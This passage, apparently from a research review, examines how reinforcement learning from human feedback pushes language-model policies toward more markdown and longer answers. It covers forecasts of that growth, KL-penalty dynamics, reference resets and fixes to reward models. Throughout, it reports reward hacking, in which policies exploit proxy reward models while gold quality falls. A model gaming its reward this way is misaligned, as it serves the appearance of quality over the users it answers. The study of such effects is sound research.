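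This test was stricter because the researchers kept the values of $\kappa$ from the first experiment, which fixed the size of each forecast before training. Across three starting policies, the covariance explained 66% of the response at step 200. Seven forecasts had the same sign for all three policies, and all seven were correct. When the researchers refitted $\kappa$ to the new runs, the covariance explained 77% of the response and prices explained 30%. They later added the other three starting policies, and the covariance with the original $\kappa$ then explained 74%.

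Formatting and length increased under all three replacements, while rent fell and the gold reward rose. More markdown therefore isn't a reliable sign that a policy is exploiting its reward model. The result is consistent with the deletion tests in which the gold models rewarded headers and bold more than the original reward model did, but it doesn't show that readers were better off.

The forecast was least accurate for headers and bold under the Llama reward model, where the policy added about 3.5 times as many as predicted. This ratio makes the error look larger than it was, because the predicted change was only 0.22 standard deviations and the actual change was about 0.8. But with all six policies, the increase was still 3.2 times the forecast, so chance in one or two runs doesn't explain the error. Under the two Qwen models, the policies added about 1.3 times the forecast.

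In the earlier runs, formatting accounted for almost none of the rent under a Llama reward model. Here, switching to a Llama reward model clearly increased headers and bold, so a small share of the rent doesn't necessarily mean that little formatting was added. However, these policies had already trained against a Qwen reward model, and a policy straight from SFT might respond differently.

It is easier to predict how much formatting a policy will add than whether quality will keep up. For the reward models with planted preferences, the same covariance predicted how the six edits would rank by their effect on rent over steps 20 to 30, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By the end of the runs, that correlation was −0.77, although the forecasts of formatting and length remained accurate. The ranking of the three replacements didn't reverse.

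### Does the forecast depend on the algorithm?

Many labs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one of the methods that divide advantages by the spread of rewards, so doubling every score changes nothing. To match, the forecast has to use normalized rewards:

$$\Delta s_k \approx \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Cov}_x\left(f_k,\; \frac{r_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}} - \frac{r_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_{\text{old}}}\right)\right]$$

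Here $\sigma_{\text{new}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ are the standard deviations of the two reward models' scores among answers to prompt $x$.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment under GRPO with three of the starting policies, in 21 runs. The normalized covariance correctly predicted all 22 stable directions and explained 75% of the response at step 200, compared with 55% for prices. The original covariance did equally well at step 200, so normalizing it made little difference.

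The result also qualifies the earlier one about reward scale, because scale alone evidently doesn't account for the covariance's advantage. GRPO removes differences in scale throughout training, and the covariance still led by 20 points. In the RLOO replication, which equalized the spread only at the start, the covariance led by 7 points. Each batch had three starting policies, so the difference between these leads could be partly noise.

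### Forecasts that start from the SFT checkpoint

A developer with much larger models has used a related method from the SFT stage onward. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. The team measured how common a behavior was at the SFT checkpoint and how much better its rewards were than those of the alternatives. They then forecast its prevalence $\pi$ with

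$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2c\,g\,\pi(1-\pi), \qquad L = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $g$ is the reward advantage in standard deviations and $c$ is a constant fitted to one completed run. A behavior with positive $g$ spreads, and one with negative $g$ declines. If $g$ is near zero, the behavior stays about as common as it was after SFT.

A version of this equation for the reward itself predicted gains across 318 training runs with a correlation of 0.79. A simpler baseline, based only on the best reward the model could reach in several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46. Reflection AI also used the same constant to predict whether unwanted behaviors would grow or shrink under different reward functions. It then used these forecasts to design filters and reward changes against several of those behaviors, including "unnecessary markdown formatting".

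This evidence is useful because it comes from another group, a far larger model and the stage at which the original growth begins. The correlation of 0.79 makes it more plausible that the approach works at scale. But it concerns rewards, not headers or bullets, so it doesn't show how accurately the approach would predict the number of headers.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, forecast the entire policy instead of one feature at a time. They start with several policies that share an SFT model but have already been through reinforcement learning on different rewards. If a new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights $\alpha_k$, the optimal new policy is

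$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x) \prod_k \left(\frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha_k}$$

The models' next-token probabilities can be combined while generating an answer, without further training. On math problems, the combination came close to a policy trained on the combined reward in both accuracy and answer length, while each original policy matched it in at most one of the two.

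To measure formatting, researchers could sample answers from the combined policy and count the markdown, without a linear approximation. But they would first need trained policies that cover the new reward. Hamidieh and colleagues provide a score for checking this coverage, based on how well the existing policies' probabilities predict the new reward on a set of sample answers.

### Emoji and other rare elements

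Wang, Zhang and colleagues made no forecast for emoji, which were not among the four features whose effect on reward they estimated. The covariance formula would work for emoji counts in principle, but it depends on variation among the sampled answers. If none of the 16 answers to any prompt contains an emoji, the covariance is zero, however much an emoji would change the reward model's score.

Forecasts can be less accurate for rare features, such as lists of outside resources. Only 3% of the starting policies' answers had such a list, and the fitted $\kappa$ was 3.9, about a tenth of the values for headers, list markers and length. An unplanned analysis left out length and used one $\kappa$ for all four features with a measured effect on reward. Those effects explained 69% of the response and the covariance only 38%, the clearest case in which they predicted growth better than the covariance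 did. Once each feature had its own $\kappa$, both methods explained at least 75%. A forecast that uses a $\kappa$ fitted to common elements such as headers may therefore greatly overstate how fast a rare one will grow.

Reflection AI's equation gives a possible reason. In the exponential-weights model, a behavior's log-odds $L$ rise at a constant rate as long as its reward advantage stays the same. In Reflection AI's version, the rate also depends on $\pi(1-\pi)$, because the policy has to produce a behavior before training can reinforce it. This factor is 0.25 for a behavior in half of all answers and about 0.02 for one in 2% of them, so for the same reward advantage, the rarer behavior's log-odds rise about 13 times more slowly. Emoji are rare in much of the public preference data, and a policy that starts with few could go a long time without adding many, even if the reward model scores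 answers with emoji higher. Testing this would require counting emoji at frequent checkpoints while training a policy that uses them occasionally with a reward model known to score them higher.

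## Does the growth level off?

In the most direct test, Wang, Zhang and colleagues made a reward model favor headers, bold text and lists more strongly, then trained policies against it for 400 steps. The formatting added by this change levelled off after roughly 50 to 130 steps, at a level that depended on the KL penalty. This result covers only the growth caused by the change in reward. The same policies also gained formatting when the reward stayed the same, and a new reference model or reward model can start the growth again.

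A flat curve can have several causes. The share of answers with formatting flattens as it nears 100%. The number of elements per answer has no such ceiling, but it can flatten because the reward model may give less for each further element, until another bullet adds no reward. The policy may also have drifted so far from its starting point that the KL penalty cancels the reward for drifting further.

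Varying $\beta$ helps to tell these explanations apart. If extra bullets add no value beyond some number per answer, policies should level off near that number even when the penalty is weak. If the penalty stops the growth, policies should use more bullets when it is weakened.

### How the KL penalty bends the curve

Suppose that training can change a policy in only one way, by making answers with more formatting more likely. Let $f$ be the number of elements in an answer, and let $\theta$ measure how far training has gone:

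$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\theta f(y)}$$

At $\theta = 0$ the policy is still at its starting point. At $\theta = 0.1$, each additional element multiplies an answer's odds by about 1.11. If the reward model gives $p$ for each element, the objective is

$$J(\theta) = p\,\mathbb{E}_\theta[f] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

As $\theta$ increases, the average of $f$ rises at a rate equal to its variance, because reweighting can only shift probability between answers that differ in formatting. The KL divergence rises at $\theta$ times that rate. The slope of the objective is therefore

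$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = (p - \beta\theta)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

The penalty has no pull at the start, when $\theta$ is zero, and pulls harder as the policy drifts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues assume natural-gradient training, which measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change. This cancels the variance and leaves

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \eta(p - \beta\theta), \qquad \theta(t) = \frac{p}{\beta}\left(1 - e^{-\eta\beta t}\right)$$

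where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For small changes, each unit of $\theta$ adds $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ elements to the average answer, so the added formatting follows what physicists call a relaxation curve:

$$\Delta s(t) = A\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right), \qquad A = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)\,p}{\beta}, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{\eta\beta}$$

$A$ is the final level. The policy gets 63% of the way there after $\tau$ steps, the time constant, and 95% after $3\tau$. If the run starts from a policy already trained on an older reward model, $p$ is the change in reward per element, and $\Delta s$ is the difference from a run that keeps the old reward.

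Doubling $\beta$ should halve both the final level and the time constant. The initial slope, $A/\tau = \eta\,\mathrm{Var}(f)\,p$, doesn't contain $\beta$, so runs with different penalties should grow at the same rate at first and separate later. Without a penalty, the curve becomes a straight line and never levels off.

### Eighteen runs at three penalties

To test these predictions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues took three of the starting policies from their forecasting experiment, each already trained for 600 steps. They trained each policy twice at each of three values of $\beta$, once against a reward model that gave higher rewards for headers, bold and list markers, and once against the placebo, which kept the original preferences. They then fitted the relaxation curve to the difference in element counts between the two runs.

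| $\beta$ | Added elements per answer, final level | Final level if it scaled with $1/\beta$ from the first row | Time constant, in steps | Elements added per step, first 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 42 | 0.150 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 28 | 0.122 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 17 | 0.137 |

At $\beta = 0.005$, the fitted curve gives $6.0 \times (1 - e^{-1})$, or about 3.8 added elements, after 28 steps and about 5.7 after 84 steps. Even the slowest of the three curves had more than nine time constants to level off, so the runs were long enough. Truncation doesn't explain the plateau, because at most 10% of answers reached the length limit in any run.

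The prediction about the initial slope held up well. The 30-step average is an imperfect measure of that slope, since the curve at $\beta = 0.01$ has covered 83% of its rise by the end of those steps. Dividing each final level by its time constant gives slopes of 0.18, 0.21 and 0.23. On either measure, the slope varied by no more than about 30% while $\beta$ quadrupled.

The other two predictions were right about the direction of the effects but overestimated their size. Doubling $\beta$ cut the final level by about 27% and the time constant by about 37%, while the theory predicts 50% for both. These estimates are rough because they come from only three starting policies. The exponent relating the final level to $\beta$ ranged from −0.24 to −0.59 across the policies, though none was close to the predicted −1.

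List markers made up about 70% of the added elements. The fitted curves explained 61% to 82% of the variation in list markers but only 23% to 45% for headers and bold, so the time constants describe the growth of lists better than that of headers and bold.

These increases of 3.9 to 7.4 elements are modest, at 12% to 23% of the roughly 32 elements per answer that the policies started with. By the end of training, policies with the higher reward produced 38.5 elements per answer at the strongest penalty and 51.9 at the weakest. Subtracting the fitted increases leaves about 35 and 44 for the placebo runs. At the weakest penalty, the placebo runs therefore gained about 12 elements without any increase in their reward for formatting, more than the 7.4 that the higher reward added.

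The fitted curves describe only the difference between the two runs, so they can't show whether total formatting had stopped rising. The totals do rule out a fixed ceiling near 38 elements, since policies with a weaker penalty produced well over that number.

### Why the growth stops short of the optimum

In a second experiment, the policies stopped well short of the predicted optimum. The experiment had 27 runs of 400 steps, at $\beta$ values of 0.00125, 0.005 and 0.02. Some runs raised the reward for formatting and others cut it by the same amount. Under a linear approximation, the added formatting at the optimum of the KL-regularized objective should equal $C/\beta$, where $C$ is the covariance between formatting and the change in reward, measured before training. When the reward was raised, $C$ was 0.273. At $\beta = 0.02$, the formula predicts about 13.7 added elements, but the reported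 results work out to about 3.6. At $\beta = 0.005$, it predicts about 55 and the policies added about 12, though a change of 55 is too large for the approximation to be reliable.

Time was not the constraint here. At $\beta = 0.02$, the median time constant after the rise was eight steps.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training contains an additional pull toward the starting point, with strength $\beta_0$, so that $\beta + \beta_0$ replaces $\beta$ in the formulas. They suggest it could come from finite step sizes or from clipping, which limits the size of each update. They estimate $\beta_0$ at 0.0065 from the first 18 runs. With that value, the final level multiplied by $\beta + \beta_0$ is 0.067, 0.069 and 0.064 at the three penalties, which is nearly constant, as the theory requires. The time constants fit less well. The formula predicts that they fall by a factor of 1.8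 between the weakest and the strongest penalty, but they fell by a factor of 2.5.

A model with $\beta_0$ and two other parameters fits the three curves almost as well as six separate parameters do. The residual sums of squares are 172 and 165, respectively. Leaving $\beta_0$ out of the smaller model raises its residual sum of squares to 648. The estimate of $\beta_0$ is imprecise, ranging from 0.0034 to 0.0186 across the three starting policies.

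The second experiment weakened the conjecture. After the rise in reward, the best-fitting $\beta_0$ was 0.0029, less than half the earlier value. After the cut in reward, it was zero, although a pull toward the starting point should resist movement in either direction. Even with a $\beta_0$ of 0.0029, the formula predicts about 12 added elements at $\beta = 0.02$ and 35 at $\beta = 0.005$, around three times what the policies added. The extra term describes how the final level changes with $\beta$ much better than it explains why that level is so low.

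A run with no KL penalty would be a sharper test of whether this extra pull exists. If $\beta_0$ is 0.0065, the added formatting in the first experiment should still level off, at about 10 elements, whereas the theory predicts no plateau without the extra pull.

The incentive to add formatting also weakened during training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues sampled new answers from the policies at step 400 and recalculated $C$. At $\beta = 0.02$, $C$ had fallen to 68% of its starting value in the policies trained with the higher reward and to 66% in the placebo policies. The placebo policies never trained on the higher reward, so the decline can't be a response to it. It seems to come from continued training in general.

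Training may make a policy's answers to the same prompt more alike, which leaves less variation to select from. Alternatively, another bullet may raise the reward less in answers that already have many. If this second effect were strong, the incentive should have fallen further in the policies that had added more formatting, and it didn't. But those policies had only about four more elements per answer than the placebo, so the effect could easily have gone undetected. Comparing the variance of element counts before and after training would help separate the two explanations.

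A one-third decline is too small to explain the shortfall. At $\beta = 0.02$, it would lower the expected final level from 13.7 elements to about 9.3. Also including the original estimate of $\beta_0$ lowers the expected level to about 7, which is still twice the observed increase.

### What happens when the reference model moves

The relaxation curve assumes that the penalty always measures drift from the same reference policy. In long runs, developers sometimes replace the reference with a recent checkpoint. This resets the measured drift to zero, so the penalty stops restraining growth, which can resume at its initial rate.

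On the fitted curve for $\beta = 0.005$, the higher reward adds about 6 elements over 400 steps with a fixed reference. If developers reset the reference every 100 steps, each segment completes 97% of its rise, and four segments add about 23 elements. This calculation assumes that the incentive stays constant, so it probably overstates the effect. It also assumes that a reset removes whatever else was holding the policy back, which may not be true if that was clipping.

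Resetting the reference model may explain part of the growth in the placebo runs. In the second experiment, the penalty measured drift from the checkpoint where the new runs began, not from the SFT model. If the first experiment used the same setup, starting the new runs reset the reference, and formatting that had levelled off under the old reference could have started growing again. The growth may also have continued because formatting had not yet levelled off by step 600. A placebo run that kept the SFT model as its reference would distinguish these explanations.

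Resetting the reference model is an established technique in reasoning training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term can come to dominate the objective as training goes on, which shrinks the updates. To prolong progress, it replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimizer. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes fixed and moving references as leading to different objectives. Training with a fixed reference optimizes for the best policy near the original model. If the reference is updated every round, each step stays small but the policy can move any distance from the original model, so training optimizes the reward as if there were no penalty.

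*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves for simplified models that repeated resets can bring a policy to the highest reward, even when the penalty is strong in each segment. If a reward model gives its highest scores to heavily formatted answers, a method with this property will move the policy toward them.

A plateau in a short run could also be a delay instead of an end point. The same work describes an artificial problem with one prompt, where the starting model needs no more than six attempts on average to produce a best answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning can still make that answer extremely rare while the average reward rises, and the reward then stays flat for a long time before it improves again. This can happen with or without a KL penalty to the starting model, but nothing similar has been shown for markdown.

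Researchers disagree about whether to move the reference when the reward is imperfect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, warns that moving the reference weakens the policy's anchor to the base model. It recommends keeping the reference fixed and using a larger $\beta$ or stopping earlier, unless the algorithm is designed for a moving reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found that resetting the reference led policies to regions where the reward model was more accurate, and that it improved results on a summarization task.

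Both positions are compatible with more markdown after a reset, but they differ over whether the reward model remains a reliable measure of quality as the policy changes. Tests by Wang, Du and colleagues give a small reason for caution about weak penalties. In an exploratory run with $\beta = 0.001$, gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, but it fell by at most 0.007 in runs at 0.01 and 0.05.

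### Evidence from repeated rounds

Studies of repeated training rounds have measured answer length more often than markdown. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO for three rounds, collecting new answers and preferences each time. Without a length penalty, answers grew quickly each round and were nearly three times as long as GPT-4's by the third. Extra passes over the first round's data brought no significant further gains. This suggests that training can level off on one set of answers and then change the model further on the next. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) also found that iterative DPO made answers significantly longer than those of the SFT model.

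Length is only a rough guide to formatting, but markdown also kept growing in the iterative DPO run on Llama 3 8B. The first round only matched the amount of markdown in a larger offline run, and later rounds went beyond it. Three rounds are too few to show where the growth ends.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports the longest controlled test of repeated rounds, though it measured reward, not style. The test ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy generated new answers, a larger reward model labeled them in place of human raters, and the researchers trained a new proxy reward model on the labels. They then trained the policy against that proxy for 6,000 steps with a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.0001$. This was ten times as many steps as in the runs by Wang, Du and colleagues, with a penalty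 50 times weaker.

Gold reward improved from round to round, but the gains shrank after the third. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an earlier formula that predicts this slowdown. The formula assumes that a policy's distance from its starting point, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, adds up across rounds. For a fixed total distance, gold reward then grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Neither result implies that style stops changing when quality does.

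Restarting each round from the SFT model was the most reliable approach. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, the drift accumulated, and policies that had overfitted to one proxy were hard to repair with the next. When they did this in every round, mean gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

The same choice probably matters for markdown. A restart from SFT discards the formatting that earlier rounds added, so the final level depends mainly on the last reward model and its penalty. A policy that continues from the previous round keeps its headers and bullets, and the level would fall only if the next reward model discouraged them. That reward model may have little data to learn this from, since few of the new comparisons will pair a formatted answer with a plain one. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by keeping the preference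 data from all earlier rounds, which would preserve some comparisons between formatted and plain answers.

A better reward model doesn't necessarily limit formatting either. All three replacements that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested increased formatting. It did level off in the final stage of the public models, but that case is different because most of the reward there no longer came from preferences.

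The 18-run experiment therefore suggests that, in a long production run with a fixed reward model, reference and penalty, the response to a stronger preference for formatting should fade within a few hundred steps. If developers change any of these between rounds, formatting should change further, but it is still unclear by how much. The most useful missing experiment would be to train the same policy against one reward model for several thousand steps, with and without reference resets, and count formatting elements per answer throughout.

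## Can the growth be reversed by changing the reward?

Lowering the reward for headers and bold text makes a trained policy use fewer of them, but usually has side effects. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues lowered this reward for policies that already used heavy formatting, formatting often fell further than forecast, and answers usually grew longer. Only the runs with a strong KL penalty reduced formatting with almost no side effects.

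### Two cuts that overshot

In the main forecasting analysis, formatting fell by 1.45 and 1.72 standard deviations under the two reward models that gave lower rewards for headers and bold. These drops were two to three times the covariance forecast, and formatting was still falling at step 200. Under the four reward models that gave higher rewards for headers, formatting rose and leveled off within about 50 steps.

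The policies wrote longer answers rather than switching to short, plain ones. Length rose by 1.28 and 1.54 standard deviations, or roughly 105 and 130 tokens on answers that started at about 500. Lower reward for headers can't be the whole reason, because answers also lengthened, by between 0.54 and 2.01 standard deviations, under the four reward models that gave more reward for headers.

Lists were harder to remove. When the reward for both headers and lists was reduced, list markers dropped by only 0.19 standard deviations, compared with a forecast of 0.63. This may be because headers and lists substitute for each other, so a policy that uses fewer headers tends to keep more of its lists. Under the reward model that favored lists more, list markers rose by 1.95 standard deviations, so that policy mostly replaced one kind of markup with another.

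A short trial would have made both edits look harmless. After 20 to 30 steps, gold reward was slightly higher than in the placebo runs, by 0.006 standard deviations for the first edit and 0.010 for the second. By steps 160 to 200, it was lower by 0.118 and 0.220. Of the six edits, the second had the highest gold reward at the early check and the lowest at the end.

### Explanations that failed

The wider spread of the edited models' scores probably explains only part of why the falls were larger than forecast. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues equalized the spread in a replication, the falls were still 1.7 times the forecast. Under GRPO, the same two edits again moved the policies furthest from their starting points.

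That extra drift was the most consistent pattern, so the researchers looked for its cause. Answer length correlated strongly with the drift in the first batch (rank correlation 0.83) but only weakly in the equal-spread batch (0.26). The variance of the reward change among answers to the same prompt had an even higher correlation in the first batch (0.94), but almost none in the equal-spread batch (−0.09). The total size of the forecast changes in the measured features failed to explain the drift in either batch. The finding that the policy drifts further after a cut held up, but its cause is unknown.

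### Equal cuts and equal rises

The six edits differed in several ways at once. The second KL experiment was a cleaner comparison. It raised the reward for formatting in some runs and cut it by the same amount in others. The researchers fixed their predictions beforehand and gave both reward models nearly the same spread of scores as the placebo.

The training labels changed by the same amount in both directions, but the resulting incentives differed in size. The initial covariance between formatting and the change in reward was only half as large for the cut (−0.136) as for the rise, so the forecast fall was half the forecast rise. The table compares the outcomes with those forecasts, which include the extra pull toward the starting point that the researchers had estimated from earlier runs. All changes are relative to the placebo.

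| $\beta$ | Rise in formatting, relative to forecast | Fall in formatting, relative to forecast | Change in length after the cut, tokens | Change in gold reward after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.35 | 1.27 | −3 | −0.01 |
| 0.005 | 0.52 | 0.53 | +150 | −0.07 |
| 0.00125 | 0.60 | 2.47 | +261 | −0.48 |

The overshoot appeared cleanly only at the strongest penalty, $\beta = 0.02$. At that setting, lowering the reward removed roughly six of the initial 32 or so elements per answer, about 90% of the reduction that the KL-regularized optimum implies, and left length and gold reward almost unchanged. This is the best evidence that a lower reward can undo some formatting without damage, though the reversal was modest.

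At $\beta = 0.005$, policies trained with the cut again ended about six elements below the placebo, but this may not be a reversal. Placebo policies in the earlier KL experiment kept gaining formatting, especially under weak penalties, so a policy six elements below the placebo could have about as much markdown as it started with. In two of the three runs with the cut, more than 10% of answers also hit the length limit, so the researchers treat this result as descriptive.

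The weakest penalty reduced formatting the most but produced the worst answers. The policy first added a little formatting, then removed it quickly after about 150 steps while its answers kept getting longer. By the end, every answer hit the limit of 1,024 tokens. Formatting fell by around 43 elements per answer, which probably left little markup.

The incentives recalculated at step 400 partly explain why the same cut had such different effects. At $\beta = 0.02$ the incentive to remove formatting had grown to 2.08 times its initial value, which is consistent with the overshoot. At $\beta = 0.005$ it had changed sign in all three policies. On the long answers these policies now wrote, the reward model built to discourage formatting favored formatting relative to the placebo, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues don't know why.

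The growth at $\beta = 0.02$ might come from increasing variety among the answers. If nearly every answer to a prompt is heavily formatted, there are few plainer ones for training to select. As plain answers become more common, the answers within each group differ more in formatting, and the same reward can have a stronger effect. This is only a guess, and it doesn't explain the change of sign.

The predictions made in advance were only partly right. The policy did drift further after the cut than after the rise, for all three starting policies at all three penalties. But gold reward didn't fall in step with that drift, so there was little support for the idea that distance itself damages quality. The prediction for the early response was also wrong, since the cut, compared with the rise, worked at only 44% to 61% of the speed that the theory predicts. The researchers recommend tracking the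 KL divergence after such a cut and recalculating the covariance partway through training.

### Separating format from quality in the reward model

The planted cuts were an experimental tool. A developer would more likely want a reward model that ignores formatting and still recognizes a good answer. Zhang and colleagues built one with two outputs, or heads. One head gives a score $r^A$ meant to represent quality, and the other gives a score $r^D$ meant to soak up the effect of bold or lists. During training the two are added together, and the usual Bradley-Terry loss applies to the sum:

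$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\Big(\big[r^A(y_w) + r^D(y_w)\big] - \big[r^A(y_l) + r^D(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

This loss alone wouldn't separate anything, since either head could learn to favor bullets. A second loss sorts out their roles. Let $n$ be the number of bold spans or list items in each answer and $\rho$ the Pearson correlation across a batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = \big|\rho(r^A, n)\big| - \rho(r^D, n)$$

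Minimizing the first term drives the correlation between the quality score and the formatting count toward zero. The second term has a minus sign, so minimizing it makes the other score rise with the count. The coefficient $\lambda_C$ weights this loss relative to the ranking loss.

After training, the developer discards the formatting head, $r^D$, and scores answers with the quality head, $r^A$. The paper states that its evaluation uses only $r^D$, but this must be a slip. The loss trains $r^D$ to rise with formatting, so a reward model that used it alone should score bold text higher almost every time. The near-even win rates in the paper make sense only for $r^A$.

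The correlation loss is unreliable when markup is rare. Fewer than 2% of answers in the training data contain bold text, so a batch of 128 would typically have two or fewer. A correlation based on two such answers is mostly noise, and with none it is undefined. Zhang and colleagues therefore reorder the data to group pairs by whether they contain the markup, and skip the correlation loss for batches that have none.

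The next table gives each reward model's results in the deletion test. The last column is the unweighted average of the model's accuracy in the four categories of RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known better answer. Before calculating accuracy, the researchers removed the pairs in which only one answer had bold text or a list.

| Reward model | Win rate of bold | Win rate of lists | Mean RewardBench accuracy |
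|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Two heads for bold, original order ($\lambda_C = 0.1$) | 56% | not reported | 76.1% |
| Two heads for bold, reordered ($\lambda_C = 0.1$) | 54.5% | not reported | 85.6% |
| Two heads for bold and lists, reordered ($\lambda_C = 0.2$) | 50.5% | 53% | 85.7% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49% | 52.5% | 78.4% |

In all versions that targeted one kind of markup, the bold win rate fell to between 52.5% and 56%, and the list win rate to between 54% and 57%. With 200 test pairs, most of these rates can't be distinguished from the 50% expected if there were no preference. Reordering had little effect on the bias, but it accounted for nearly all the difference in accuracy. Without it, correcting for bold lowered accuracy by more than eight points.

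Deleting every pair that contained formatting worked just as well against the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and lowered the reward model's accuracy by six points. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) adopts the same setup and gives the same 89% and 92.5% for the uncorrected model, so it isn't an independent check on this.

These win rates are for a reward model. A policy trained on it could still add markdown, as happened with the reward model trained without formatted answers. The correlation loss might reduce this risk because it compares whole answers, including any thoroughness that comes with the formatting, instead of copies with the formatting removed. But it compares answers across a batch of different prompts, whereas reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues did use the corrected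 scores to rank eight existing chat models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up two places to first, and Llama 3 70B dropped three to fifth.

### Newer repairs and their costs

More recent methods try to avoid retraining or losing data. *SteerRM* (2026) leaves the reward model's weights unchanged. It generates pairs with the same content in markdown and in plain text, then uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features, to find the features that respond to markdown. It suppresses those features while the model scores an answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also intervenes at scoring time, to counter biases toward length, extra paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text.

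Any repair of this kind has to set how much weight style gets, which involves a trade-off. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports the effect on RM-Bench. Accuracy rose from 42.0% to 54.3% on the benchmark's hard pairs, where style points toward the worse answer, but fell from 87.6% to 74.0% on the easy pairs, where style points toward the better one. The average over the easy, normal and hard pairs barely changed, from 66.5% to 65.7%, so the repaired model got different pairs wrong rather than fewer. A cruder correction based only on length raised accuracy on hard pairs to 72.0% but lowered it on easy pairs to 46.3%, which is worse than guessing.

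That trade may not be worth making if a policy's best answers really are the structured ones, because a reward model that relies less on style may reinforce them less reliably. Before training, a developer could use the covariance forecast to estimate how much the use of headers and bullets will change.

### Penalties during training

Another option is to keep the reward model and charge the policy for unwanted habits. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, let a language model write the charges while training runs. Every five steps it reads 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for habits that the reward model seems to be encouraging, and adds at most one new penalty. A smaller judge model then checks every answer against the active list. The reward becomes

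$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j} h_j(x,y)$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled answers triggers it.

The test used a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, trained for 200 steps to reply as a clinical counselor. With the reward model alone, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With penalties added, the share rose the same way until a penalty for that opening took effect. By the end of training, replies averaged more than four of the listed habits without penalties and fewer than two with them. Under the penalties, common habits persisted at low rates, while some rarer ones disappeared within a few steps. Scores on an outside counseling benchmark held up better with penalties, averaging 3.84 late in training, compared with 3.39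 without them.

A penalty could plausibly reduce unneeded headers too, since they are a surface habit like opening with "Okay". But a yes-or-no penalty would take as much reward from an answer with one needless bullet as from an answer with twenty. The model could then learn to use markup in fewer answers without using less in the answers that still have it. A penalty for each element would avoid this, but it would also penalize recipes and instructions that benefit from a list.

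Baldo and colleagues then tried to fix the reward model. To the original 30,000 or so training pairs, they added about 15,000 in which a highly scored answer without the listed habits was preferred to one with them. The model's accuracy on test pairs was practically unchanged, at 78.6%. A new policy trained against it still declined on the outside benchmark while its reward kept rising, and it picked up mostly different habits. Removing only the preference for headers may have a similar result, since the policies that dropped headers used lists instead.

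Another option is to penalize length, since longer answers have more room for markup. Wang, Du and colleagues tried this on the Qwen policy and reward model in which formatting had accounted for 35% of the rent. They tuned the penalty in 150-step runs to keep answers near their SFT length of 240 tokens. Over 600 steps, answers shrank to 152 tokens, and judges preferred them to the SFT policy's answers 60% of the time, down from 67% without a penalty. The judges may favor longer answers, which would exaggerate the loss. Taking the lower of two reward models' scores did no better, as answers grew to 728 tokens and won 61% of the time.

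Random checks against the gold reward worked better than either. For a fraction of the answers, the researchers replaced the proxy reward with

$$R = z_{\text{gold}} - F \cdot \max(0, \text{rent} - \tau)$$

so an answer with more rent than the tolerance $\tau$ paid a fine, scaled by $F$. Checking 20% of answers with a mild fine raised the win rate to 71% and cut the unbacked share of the proxy gain from 41% to 11%. This approach needs no list of forbidden markup. It discourages headers only where the gold models value them less than the proxy does, and it would leave alone any formatting that both overrate. The published results for these runs cover quality, rent and length, so the effect on the number of headers and bullets is unknown.

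### What a rubric pays for

Some developers replace the single score with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. Markup then earns reward only if a criterion mentions it or if it influences the judge's verdicts on other criteria. The instructions for writing rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) give essential facts a weight of 5 and optional items, such as helpful style, a weight of 1 or 2.

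A formatting criterion with a small weight can still affect training. If every answer to a prompt contains the essential facts, the answers score the same on those facts, and an optional point for neat presentation could decide which one the update favors. Under GRPO, even a one-point difference produces a full-sized update when the answers otherwise score the same.

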